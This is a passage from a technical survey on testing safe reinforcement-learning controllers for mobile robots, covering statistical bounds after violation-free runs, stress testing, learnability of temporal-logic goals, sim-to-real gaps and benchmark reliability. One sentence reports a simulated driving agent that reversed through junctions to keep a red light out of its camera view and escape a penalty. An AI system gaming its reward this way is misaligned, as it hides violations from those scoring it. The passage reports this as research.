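Coverage here means the share of runs in which the obstacle stays inside its predicted regions throughout. The benchmark should report it separately from collisions, since a wrong prediction does no harm when the obstacle is far from the robot. It should also report coverage for just the runs in which the obstacle comes within 1 m of the robot. If only 5% of runs meet that condition, the predictions could fail in all of them and overall coverage could still be 95%.

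## Working out what a finite number of runs shows

A controller that finishes 500 evaluation episodes in the arena without a collision may still have a collision risk of about 0.6% per episode. It may also have avoided collisions by hardly moving. Well-chosen measurements can detect this lack of movement, and a short calculation shows how high the collision risk could still be after that many episodes without a collision.

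### What to measure

A robot that parks in a corner may never collide, but it also never completes the task, so a benchmark should report success and timeout rates alongside the violation rate.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) combines safety and success in one score, the share of episodes in which the robot meets its goal and stays within its safety budget. The score is designed for buyers who can send a controller observations and receive its actions, but cannot look inside it. The parked robot, "safe but useless" in the paper's terms, scores zero. A single score is convenient for accepting or rejecting a controller, but it does not separate timeouts from crashes.

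Completion time is harder to report fairly, because only successful episodes have one. Suppose controller A succeeds in the easiest 60% of episodes, taking 20 s each, and times out in the rest. Controller B also takes 20 s in those episodes, succeeds in another 30% in 60 s each, and times out in the last 10%. Over successful episodes, the average is 20 s for A and 33 s for B, so the better controller looks slower. Counting each timeout as the full 100 s time limit reverses the order, with 52 s for A and 40 s for B. Collisions need different treatment, because a crash after 5 s should not count as a fast completion. A graph of the share of episodes completed by each moment handles both timeouts and crashes, since neither ever counts as completed.

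A count of a shield's interventions is more useful with a record of where the robot was each time. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) maps success rates for each pair of starting position and goal in a task where a cart balances a pole. Success was lower near the ends of the track, where the safety policy tended to keep the cart from its goal. A single average would have hidden this. In the arena, a similar map could show that the robot rarely reaches a blue region in a corner.

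A benchmark should count violations during training separately if the robot will learn outside a simulator. Guo and colleagues trained for 15 million steps, which takes at least 15,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. If 1% of those episodes included a collision, there would be at least 150 collisions before evaluation began. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the percentage of policies during training whose estimated average cost meets a constraint. Like the cost threshold in Safety-Gymnasium, this constraint does not rule out collisions.

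Training violations also need to be reported with a success rate. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, warn that heavy penalties for early violations can trap a learner in overly cautious behaviour.

### The bound for zero violations

Suppose each episode independently ends in a violation with probability p. The probability that N episodes are all clean is then (1 − p)^N. If p were e or more, this probability would be at most (1 − e)^N. After N clean runs, an experimenter can therefore state that p is below e with confidence

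1 − (1 − e)^N.

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for e gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the risk of a violation is 0.6% per episode, the chance of at least one violation over 100 episodes is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%. In the arena, 100 episodes take less than three hours.

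The 95% confidence level applies to a single use of the method. Suppose a designer tests 20 versions of a controller for 100 runs each, and every version has a 3% risk of a violation per run. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing its runs without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. A version that passes needs to be retested with new random seeds.

When some runs end in violations, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, this is the largest violation probability p for which there is still a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer violations in N runs. With 500 runs, the bound is about 0.95% for one violation and 2.1% for five. With no violations, it equals the formula above. The common textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width in that case, which would wrongly imply that 100 clean runs prove there is no risk.

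Papers should specify whether a limit is one-sided or two-sided. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. The formula above gives 86.1%, because it puts the whole 5% on one side instead of splitting it between a lower and an upper limit.

Comparing two policies can take many more runs. According to the survey, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By a similar calculation, distinguishing violation rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per policy.

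The bound applies only to the mix of episodes in the test. If the obstacle came within 1 m of the robot in 100 of the 500 clean runs, the bound is 0.6% across all episodes but 3% for episodes with a close encounter. The same controller could therefore be five times as risky in a busier arena where every episode has a close encounter.

Test runs can also contradict a computed guarantee. In *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) calculated lower bounds on the probability that a simulated quadcopter reaches a target without entering fixed unsafe areas. In their simplest scene the bound was 99.5%, but only 91 of 100 test runs succeeded. In another scene the bound was 72%, and 59 succeeded.

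They attribute these gaps to sampling error, since they used only 100 test runs and estimated the quadcopter's movements from 200 samples per command. The small number of test runs cannot explain the gap in the simplest scene. If the true success rate were 99.5%, the chance of nine or more failures in 100 runs would be less than one in 100 million. The 200 samples are a more likely cause, because the theorem assumes exact probabilities for the quadcopter's movements.

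### Why 500 runs may not be 500 tests

The zero-violation bound assumes independent runs of one controller, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator for every episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. Repeating the same five obstacle routes 100 times each would not give 500 independent runs. *Physical AI* notes that trials on physical robots may also be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous operation.

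Runs that share a trained policy are also dependent. Guo and colleagues' 500 runs of each method came from five separately trained policies. If all 500 were clean, the average risk of the five policies would be below 0.6% at 95% confidence. But one policy could have a risk of nearly 3% and the others none, so someone who installs one of these policies can rely only on its own 100 runs.

The evidence about the training method is weaker still. Suppose one training run in five produces a dangerous policy and the others produce perfectly safe ones. The chance that five training runs all produce safe policies is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, and even a million evaluation episodes of those policies would then show no violations. With N = 5, the zero-violation formula supports only the conclusion that fewer than 45% of training runs go wrong.

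Jackermeier and colleagues avoid this problem in Jaxolotl by treating each trained policy as one observation. They train 10 policies per method, run each for 512 episodes on every task, and average each policy's results over the tasks. This gives ten numbers per method. The score is their mean m, with a 95% confidence interval of

m ± 2.26 s/√10,

where s is the standard deviation of the ten numbers and 2.26 comes from Student's t-distribution. Running more evaluation episodes makes each number more precise, but learning how much policies vary takes more training runs.

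This variation can be large. On Jaxolotl's robot arm, GCRL-LTL's success rate was 55% ± 27 percentage points, while SemLTL's was 51% ± 5. The averages are similar, but the intervals imply a standard deviation between policies of about 38 points for GCRL-LTL and 7 points for SemLTL. The result of a single training run is therefore much less predictable with GCRL-LTL.

The survey notes that researchers are commonly advised to use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Jackermeier and colleagues instead use the ordinary mean so that poor results on difficult tasks still count. The ordinary mean is also better for safety. If five policies have violation rates of 0%, 0%, 1%, 1% and 8%, their mean is 2%, but dropping the best and worst policies reduces it to 0.7%.

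The t-interval is less suitable for rare violations. For these five policies it runs from −2.2% to 6.2%, even though a violation rate cannot be negative. If no violations are observed for any policy, the interval has zero width. A benchmark can use Jaxolotl's protocol for success rates and also report each policy's violations with a Clopper–Pearson bound.

### A sampled guarantee for an evasion rule

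Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, made this kind of test part of building a controller. In their task, a wheeled robot drives to a goal while avoiding one moving obstacle that does not react to it. The safety rule is an STL formula that prescribes how the robot must get out of the way:

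G((obstacle ahead ∧ predicted distance ≤ 0.4 m) → correct evasion).

The predicted distance is the smallest distance between robot and obstacle over the next second if both keep their present heading and speed. To evade correctly, the robot turns to the prescribed side, at no more than 1.5 rad/s, until it is at right angles to the straight line from its start to the goal. It may then drive straight on. The prescribed side depends on the obstacle's relative position and heading. Ships have similar rules, which make their manoeuvres predictable to other crews.

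A robot that evades correctly but still collides satisfies the formula, so a guarantee that the robot satisfies it is weaker than a guarantee that the robot meets the arena's "never touch" rule.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers take a hand-built safe controller and add small random changes to its speed and turning commands. They test it in simulation, widen the range of changes until a test fails, and keep the widest range that passed.
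2. A reinforcement learner chooses the changes within this range. Its reward is the extra progress it makes towards the goal compared with the hand-built controller, and includes no term for safety.
3. The researchers test the learned policy in the same way as the original controller.

The last step is necessary because the learner does not choose its changes at random. By the end of training, it mostly chose changes near the edge of the permitted range.

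Each test relies on a theorem about the worst of N runs. Every run starts from an independently and uniformly sampled state and receives a robustness score. If ρ* is the lowest of these scores, then with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run has a probability of at least 1 − ε of scoring ρ* or more. This guarantee fails only if all N runs miss the worst fraction ε of outcomes, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. The theorem doesn't require a model of the obstacle, but new runs must come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

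Krasowski and colleagues used 50 runs and ε = 0.05, which gives a confidence of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92.3%. Nine more runs would have raised it to 95%.

A run that breaks the rule scores −1. Any other run scores zero or more, depending on how close to the goal the robot gets and how quickly it finishes. The score therefore does not measure how narrowly the robot avoided the obstacle. The lowest of the 50 scores was 0.276 for the hand-built controller, both with and without random changes, and 0.221 for the learned policy. Each result gives 92.3% confidence that at most one run in 20 breaks the rule. The other runs must also involve some progress, because a robot that never moves scores zero.

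Learning improved performance only slightly, if at all. After about 50,000 training steps, the learner scored higher than the hand-built controller on the progress measure used for its reward. Over 200 simulated runs, however, average robustness was 0.78 for the learned policy and 0.76 for the hand-built controller, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.35, so chance could easily explain the difference. The learner could also change speed by only 0.002 m/s and turning rate by only 0.01 rad/s, which over ten seconds adds up to 2 cm and about 6 degrees. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a learner can preserve a good controller's compliance than that it can improve the controller's performance.

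The researchers then tested the controllers on the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory of small mobile robots. The learned policy ran in real time without optimising the code, because it does not have to predict whether each action is safe while driving. The paper shows two physical runs for each controller. The lower score was 0.114 for the learned policy and 0.089 for the hand-built one, both below the lowest scores in simulation. The theorem allows this in up to 5% of runs. Krasowski and colleagues explain that low scores mainly occur when the robot has to evade an obstacle and runs out of time before returning to its path. The test shows that the policy can run on hardware, but it gives no violation rate there because the paper does not report the number of physical runs.

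### Searching for failures

Estimating the probability of a rare failure from random runs can take too many simulations to be practical, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out. *Falsification* searches for failures deliberately. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it as finding a starting state and an input signal for which the simulated trajectory violates an STL formula.

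In the arena, the input could be a list of 20 obstacle headings, one for every five seconds, and a program could search for the list that gives the smallest clearance. Robustness does not change smoothly with the input, so these programs often search without using its gradient.

*Adaptive stress testing* trains a reinforcement learner to cause failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a commercial self-driving truck system in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in front. The learner adds noise to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. It receives a higher reward for more likely noise and a penalty if the vehicles don't collide, which grows with the distance between them. The researchers also trained a diffusion model to generate new noise patterns, repeatedly retraining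 it on the 30% of patterns that brought the vehicles closest together.

| How the noise was chosen | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

These results are consistent with each other. The random runs put the collision probability below about 0.15% under the assumed noise, at 95% confidence, and the searches prove that collisions are possible. The 94.6% measures how well the search causes collisions, not how often the truck crashes. Warner and colleagues moved this figure between 3% and 100% by changing only the stress test's settings.

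A count of failures from a search can also be misleading about their causes. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The diffusion model found more varied and more likely failures, but four of its nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not brake hard enough.

*Importance sampling* can estimate a failure rate from search results. It weights each run by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the search. Suppose the arena's obstacle normally swerves towards the robot in 1% of runs, and a search raises this to 50%. If one swerve in five causes a collision and nothing else does, 10% of the search's runs end in a collision. Each of these has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%, which matches the true rate of 1% × 20%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial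 Sets* (2026) develops an estimator of this kind whose guarantee holds for a finite number of samples.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the search covers the possible failures poorly, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains. For example, if a search never makes the obstacle approach from behind, the estimate leaves out every such collision.

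The weights cannot be calculated for an unmodelled obstacle, because they depend on how likely each movement is in normal operation, and a speed limit of 0.6 m/s does not provide those probabilities. Without them, there is not even a single violation rate to estimate. A search can still be useful, because one collision with an obstacle that kept to its limit shows that a claimed guarantee is false or that the code does not match the proof. But a search that finds no collisions gives no bound of the kind that random runs without violations provide.

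### Which goals can be learned with a guarantee

Finite data also limit the guarantees a learning algorithm can provide before anyone tests its policy. An algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) for an LTL goal if, after a finite number of samples, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The required number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always clear whether a run satisfies the formula.

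In their simplest example, an agent must eventually reach a goal. It has two actions in its starting state. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Repeating the right action forever guarantees success. But the agent cannot tell which action is right until it has left the starting state at least once, and the chance of that within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. Yang and colleagues show that the algorithm needs at least

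log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples if p is 1%, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number of samples an algorithm uses, some smaller p makes it insufficient. The formula "never reach the dead end" has the same problem.

The arena's formula has no deadline, so this negative result applies to it. If the task includes the 1,000-step limit, the formula becomes learnable in principle. But the positive result covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it would apply to a grid version of the arena but not to the continuous arena.

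Evaluation is easier because the policy is fixed. Five hundred episodes without a violation put an upper limit on the policy's risk of one over 1,000 steps, but not over an unlimited time.

Other researchers obtain guarantees for goals without a deadline by assuming more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, describe earlier algorithms that must be given either the possible transitions or the smallest probability of any possible transition. Their own algorithm must be given the *recurrence time*, which is roughly how long a run takes to settle into its long-term behaviour and visit every state in it twice. With that number, it needs only a polynomial number of samples. It explores by treating any action it has tried too few times as leading to success.

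Perez and colleagues also show how to calculate an upper limit on the recurrence time from the smallest transition probability, but this limit can be enormous. With 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps.

A simulator that lets the agent try any action from any state also helps. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) uses one to obtain a finite-sample guarantee for goals that the agent must reach repeatedly under a constraint. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers learning with such a simulator too, so the simulator cannot be enough on its own, and the number of samples must also depend on some property of the environment.

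*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't need the smallest transition probability as an input. It assumes that this probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and requires a more accurate policy at each stage. Once the assumed value is no larger than the true one, the finite-sample guarantee for each stage holds. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. But a user who doesn't know the environment's probabilities can't tell when that has happened, so stopping after any particular stage gives no guarantee about the current policy.

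Knowing an unmodelled obstacle's speed limit gives these algorithms only part of the knowledge they need. The limit rules out some transitions but does not show that the others can happen or how likely they are. The algorithms also assume that transition probabilities stay the same throughout training, which is false if the obstacle changes its behaviour as the robot learns.

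## Checking whether results hold outside the simulator

In the simulated arena, the robot moves exactly as commanded and its labels are always correct. A physical robot's wheels slip, its camera may mistake a shadow for the blue region, and the forklift it has to avoid doesn't move according to the simulator's code. The robot may also satisfy the formula while moving in a way that alarms people nearby.

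| What differs | How the failure shows | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's motion, including slip and delay | It overshoots or clips obstacles, usually in the same kinds of manoeuvre | Send the same commands to the robot and the simulator, then compare the paths |
| The labels | It heads for green without having visited blue | Compare its own labels with those from an external tracking system |
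| The obstacles | Collisions follow movements that never occurred in simulation | Record real obstacles and check them against the assumed limits |
| The formula | Runs count as successes, but people who watch them object | Show people recordings of successful runs, including the narrowest escapes |

Several of these can contribute to one collision, so it helps to introduce them one at a time. The experimenter can first run the physical robot in an empty arena, using ceiling cameras to track its exact position and simulating the obstacles in software. Any new collisions then come from the robot's motion or from delay. The next stage replaces the cameras with the robot's own sensors, and the last replaces the simulated obstacles with real ones. Testing in stages matters for learned policies because, as Manganaris and colleagues note, they generalise poorly to conditions outside their training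 data.

A more realistic simulator cannot reveal a fault in the formula. "Never touch" allows the robot to pass 1 cm from a person at full speed, and that run would satisfy the formula both in the simulator and on the physical robot. Siu and colleagues found that people are poor judges of written specifications, so it is better to show them runs. If they object to fast, close passes, the designer can add G(near → slow), where "near" means a clearance below 0.5 m and "slow" means a speed below 0.3 m/s.

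### When sensors produce wrong labels

SpecRLBench computes its labels from the simulator's true state, whereas a physical robot has to infer them from sensor readings. Most methods for learning a task's automaton from experience also assume perfect labels, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*.

A brief sensor error can leave an automaton permanently in the wrong state. Suppose the arena robot's sensor wrongly reports "blue" in 1% of the steps it spends outside blue. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. A single false report permanently moves the robot's automaton to "seeking green". The robot then drives to green and stops, while the scoring program, which has the true labels, records a timeout. Missing one "blue" label does less harm, because the sensor can still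 report blue at the next step.

Even a good sensor can produce mostly false reports of a rare event. If a robot spends 1% of its steps in a blue area, and its sensor reports blue in 95% of those steps and 1% of all others, a "blue" report is correct only 49% of the time. Parac and colleagues therefore use the sensor's error rates to calculate the probability of each event, and keep a probability for every automaton state instead of choosing one.

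The calculation becomes harder when errors repeat. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, illustrate this with a robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. They compare three ways of tracking the automaton:

- **Accept the likeliest label.** At one pyrite cell, the robot's estimate of the chance of gold is 60%. It digs there, registers "gold" and leaves for the depot.
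- **Update probabilities as if errors were independent.** If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, the calculated probability that the robot has found some is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true probability stays at 30%, because every dig in that cell has the same result.
- **Predict the automaton state from the whole history.** A trained network can learn that digging again in the same place adds no information.

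In a driving task, the agent had only a forward-facing camera and received a delayed penalty for running a red light. With the first method, it often reversed through the junction, which kept the light out of its view. A benchmark that counted violations from the agent's own labels could miss these runs.

The third method performed about as well as an agent with true labels in all the test environments. However, the network needs examples with the correct automaton states. Li and colleagues warn that there may be too few such examples for rare transitions, and in the arena the rare transition is a collision.

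Parac and colleagues tested their method in a world with 12 moving balls, where the agent has to touch certain colours in order. The agent learned the automaton from noisy labels and performed about as well as agents that received the correct automaton. But it always received correct information about whether an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded, which a robot outside a laboratory usually lacks.

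A benchmark can add both kinds of error. One version would flip labels at random, and another would include a patch of floor that always looks blue. A controller that handles random flips may still fail when the same patch is mislabelled every time.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and robot

The difference in motion is the easiest to measure. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use this procedure:

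1. Move the robot to a randomly chosen state and give it a randomly chosen command.
2. Give a simple model the same starting state and command.
3. After one time step of the model, measure the distance between the two resulting states.
4. Repeat this N times and keep the largest distance.

The theorem about the worst of N test runs also applies here, with the largest gap in place of the lowest score. For a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, the largest gap in 600 samples was 0.198, which gives 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of new samples from the same distribution exceed it. When the researchers checked a total of 2,400 samples, fewer than 0.5% exceeded 0.198.

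The 0.198 figure combines position in metres with heading in radians, so it is not a clearance in metres. The robot drives at up to 0.2 m/s and each step lasts 0.033 s, so it moves less than 7 mm per step, and most of the gap is probably in its heading. A designer who wants a safety margin should measure position and heading separately.

Akella and colleagues next test controllers in a simulation that adds a random disturbance, up to the measured size, to every step of the model. They accept a controller once they have 95% confidence that its probability of success is at least 99%, which takes about 300 runs without a failure.

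The procedure has two weaknesses for long runs. The bound applies to each step separately, so if each step has an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding it, only about 37% of 200-step runs would stay within it throughout. Random disturbances also tend to cancel out, while a worn wheel pushes the robot the same way at every step. After 100 steps, steady errors of 1 cm per step add up to 1 m, while random errors of that size typically add up to about 10 cm. The simulation should therefore include both kinds of error.

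The gap also depends on the robot's environment. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a related method that could distinguish environments by their measured gaps. A gap measured on a laboratory floor may underestimate the gap in a wet warehouse.

A robot may also follow its model closely on a straight line but poorly in a turn, which a single number cannot show. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) instead calculate a gap that varies with the state and the command. They compare a simple model of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. They run the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and command because the same command does not always produce the same movement.

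A controller built with their earlier method, which ignored this randomness, collided with fixed obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The controller built with the new method had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Every run began from the same state, so the result supports a collision risk below 0.3% only for that starting state.

The proof is weaker than these results might suggest, because it gives 95.95% confidence only that the *average* path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. In the arena, the average path could pass 0.7 m from the obstacle's centre while one run in ten passes at 0.4 m and collides. The calculated gap is also very cautious, allowing a position error of about 0.11 m in each 0.01 s step, when the robot can drive only 0.01 m in that time. Nearly all of this 0.11 m accounts for sampling error and for states between the sampled ones, so more data would reduce it.

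This comparison did not use a physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work.

### Adding the gap to the arena's safety margin

Suppose measurements show that the arena robot always stays within 0.1 m of its simulated position. If the simulated robot's centre is more than 0.6 m from the obstacle's, the real distance is more than 0.5 m, so the two discs do not touch. The test should therefore report "hit" at 0.6 m instead of 0.5 m.

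The goals need a margin too. If the blue goal has a radius of 0.5 m, the simulator should count a visit only within 0.4 m of its centre. Otherwise the simulated robot could enter the goal while the real one stops just outside.

These margins add 44% to the area around the obstacle that the robot's centre must avoid. An obstacle that guards a circular region can now keep the robot out if the region's radius in the test is up to 1.5 m, up from 1.25 m. Some episodes that a controller could have won therefore become impossible to win.

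The bound of 0.1 m has to hold for the whole run, with the controller switched on. Feedback corrects many small errors but can magnify others. If the obstacle is straight ahead, a difference of 1 cm may decide whether the policy passes on the left or the right, and the real and simulated paths could then be more than a metre apart. In such cases it is safer to measure the error at each step and apply it as a disturbance in the simulator, as Akella and colleagues do.

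Any delay that the measurements leave out can quickly use up the margin. Discs approaching each other at a combined 1.6 m/s cover 0.1 m in about 0.06 s, less than one time step.

Above all, the margin does not cover new obstacle behaviour. The obstacle may exceed its assumed speed limit, turn in ways that were absent from the policy's training, or change its behaviour because the robot has a new policy. Measuring the robot more accurately does not solve these problems. The extra 0.1 m also does not help if the sensors miss an obstacle.

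### Hardware tests with moving obstacles

Akella and colleagues tested their chosen controller on the Robotarium in layouts with up to three goals, ten fixed obstacles and three moving obstacles that it did not control. All 40 randomised runs succeeded, as did ten runs of a four-legged robot among fixed obstacles.

If the runs are independent, 40 successes without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 7.2%. Ten show that it is below 26%. The simulated tests supported a limit of 1%. Showing the same limit on hardware would take 299 runs without a failure, or up to 8.3 hours of driving if each run lasts as long as an arena episode. That is practical for a small laboratory robot, but much harder for a large one that needs a safety crew.

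#### A controller that does not learn

*Spatiotemporal Tubes for Probabilistic Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Task in Uncertain Dynamic Environment* (Upadhyay, Das and Jagtap, 2025) is a useful comparison because its controller uses no reinforcement learning. The robot has to reach a target and stay there while avoiding moving obstacles whose positions are known only approximately.

The controller calculates a moving disc, called a tube, and keeps the robot inside it. One term pulls the centre of the tube towards the target. When the probability of avoiding an obstacle falls below a threshold, other terms push the centre away from the obstacle and to one side. The tube also narrows near obstacles. The controller needs no detailed model of the robot, since feedback corrects for unknown dynamics and bounded disturbances. Users therefore don't have to measure the difference between simulated and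 real motion first.

Upadhyay and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the target in finite time and that, at every moment, it avoids each obstacle with at least a chosen probability. If the error in the obstacle's estimated position in the arena has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in each direction, a robot 0.5 + 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.73 m from the estimated position has at least a 99% chance of avoiding contact at that moment. The chance of avoiding contact throughout a run may be lower.

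The proof assumes that position errors follow a normal distribution of known spread, that the obstacles eventually stay far enough from the tube for the robot to reach its target, and that the robot's commands have no upper limit. As the avoidance probability approaches its minimum, the push on the tube grows without bound. The proof therefore does not require the obstacles' top speed to be known, but the tube may have to move faster than a real robot can. The arena's robot cannot exceed 1 m/s, so the guarantee would not apply there without a further proof.

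In the hardware test, a robot that can drive in any direction avoided four moving obstacles, each with a radius of 0.15 m. The researchers ran three cases with the same obstacle starting positions and velocities but different levels of uncertainty, and the robot made wider detours around the more uncertain obstacles. A robot arm also moved an object past two obstacles, even when the researchers jerked the arm. Since the researchers set the uncertainty levels themselves, these tests do not check whether real sensor errors follow the assumed distribution.

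The table compares these tests with the humanoid run that Park and colleagues reported for DODGER.

| Robot | Moving obstacles | Runs reported | Obstacle speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium robot, simulation-tested controller | 3 | 40 | Not stated | All succeeded |
| Omnidirectional robot, tube controller | 4 | 3 cases, repeats not stated | Not stated | No failures reported |
| Humanoid, DODGER | 5 pedestrians | 1 | Up to an estimated 0.895 m/s | Reached its goal without a collision |

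Krasowski and colleagues published two runs per controller from their Robotarium test, which used one moving obstacle. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports that learned safety functions avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed methods in simulations and hardware experiments, particularly when obstacles moved.

Only the DODGER policy in the table was trained with reinforcement learning, and it has the fewest runs. These experiments show that the controllers can work on physical robots, but none gives a precise collision rate. Obstacle speeds are missing for two of the three tests, so we can't tell how demanding those tests were. A benchmark could run the tube controller in the same scenes as a learned policy to check whether training brings a measurable benefit there.

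### How much to read into a ranking

A benchmark ranking may be unreliable even inside the simulator. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each in 14 simple environments to closely approximate the true results. They then checked how well smaller samples recovered the ranking. A common method of calculating confidence intervals was unreliable with fewer than 100 training runs per algorithm and environment, and identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs. Many highly cited papers use one to five runs.

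The number of trained policies needed per method depends on how close the results are. GenZ-LTL's lead of 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks in SpecRLBench's ZoneEnv is too wide to dismiss, even with only five policies per method. But five are too few to rank DeepLTL above RAD-embeddings, which was two points behind, especially since DeepLTL's success rate had a standard deviation of 10 points.

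We may still learn little about real robots from a reliable ranking. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their environments, which use coloured zones as goals, are "relatively abstract". Their robot arm visits regions but never grasps anything. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which discusses the popular Hopper environment, argues that researchers need to do more to establish what their benchmarks represent.

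Researchers can also tune a method to a benchmark suite unintentionally. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns that a focus on performance risks overfitting to academic benchmarks, which makes methods harder to transfer to new problems. Every change a team keeps because it improves the score adapts the method to the suite's zones, sensors and obstacle motions, even if no information leaks into the policy. Keeping one environment unused until the method is final gives a fairer test.

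These objections apply mainly to using benchmarks to rank algorithms. Jordan and colleagues recommend *scientific testing*, which uses controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. Of 144 empirical papers from a major 2022 conference, they found that 51 contained such experiments and 131 contained benchmark comparisons. Simple environments suit these experiments because fewer things can explain the result. Castro likewise argues that a set of old video games remains useful for understanding algorithms even though many researchers consider it saturated.

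In the arena, an experimenter can rerun the same policy from the same starting positions and change only the obstacle's top speed, the delay or the error rate of the labels. Real pedestrians make such exact repetition nearly impossible. The experimenter can also make an obstacle chase the robot at full speed until they collide, which would be unsafe with a person.

A benchmark ranking is therefore weak evidence for choosing which controller to install, and estimating the violation rate at a particular site requires data from that site. Controlled comparisons can still provide strong evidence about why a controller fails.

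### A checklist for a safety claim

A claim that a controller is safe should come with five pieces of information. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical example from the arena.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The exact formula, the meaning of each label and the time limit | ¬hit U (blue ∧ (¬hit U (green ∧ ¬hit))), with "hit" at 0.6 m and a limit of 1,000 steps |
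| Obstacle assumptions | Number, size, limits on motion and the rules used in testing | One disc, 0.3 m radius, at most 0.6 m/s; bouncing, random and pursuing motion |
| Knowledge granted | Everything the controller observes or assumes, and any differences between controllers | Exact current position and top speed, but no heading; the same for every controller |
| Number of runs | Trained policies, episodes per policy, close encounters and all outcomes | One policy, 500 new episodes, no violations, 460 successes and 40 timeouts; risk below 0.6% at 95% confidence, or below 1% for the 300 episodes with an encounter within 1 m |
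| Conditions not tested | Known differences from the place of use | Several obstacles, speeds above 0.6 m/s, hidden obstacles, wrong labels and any physical robot |
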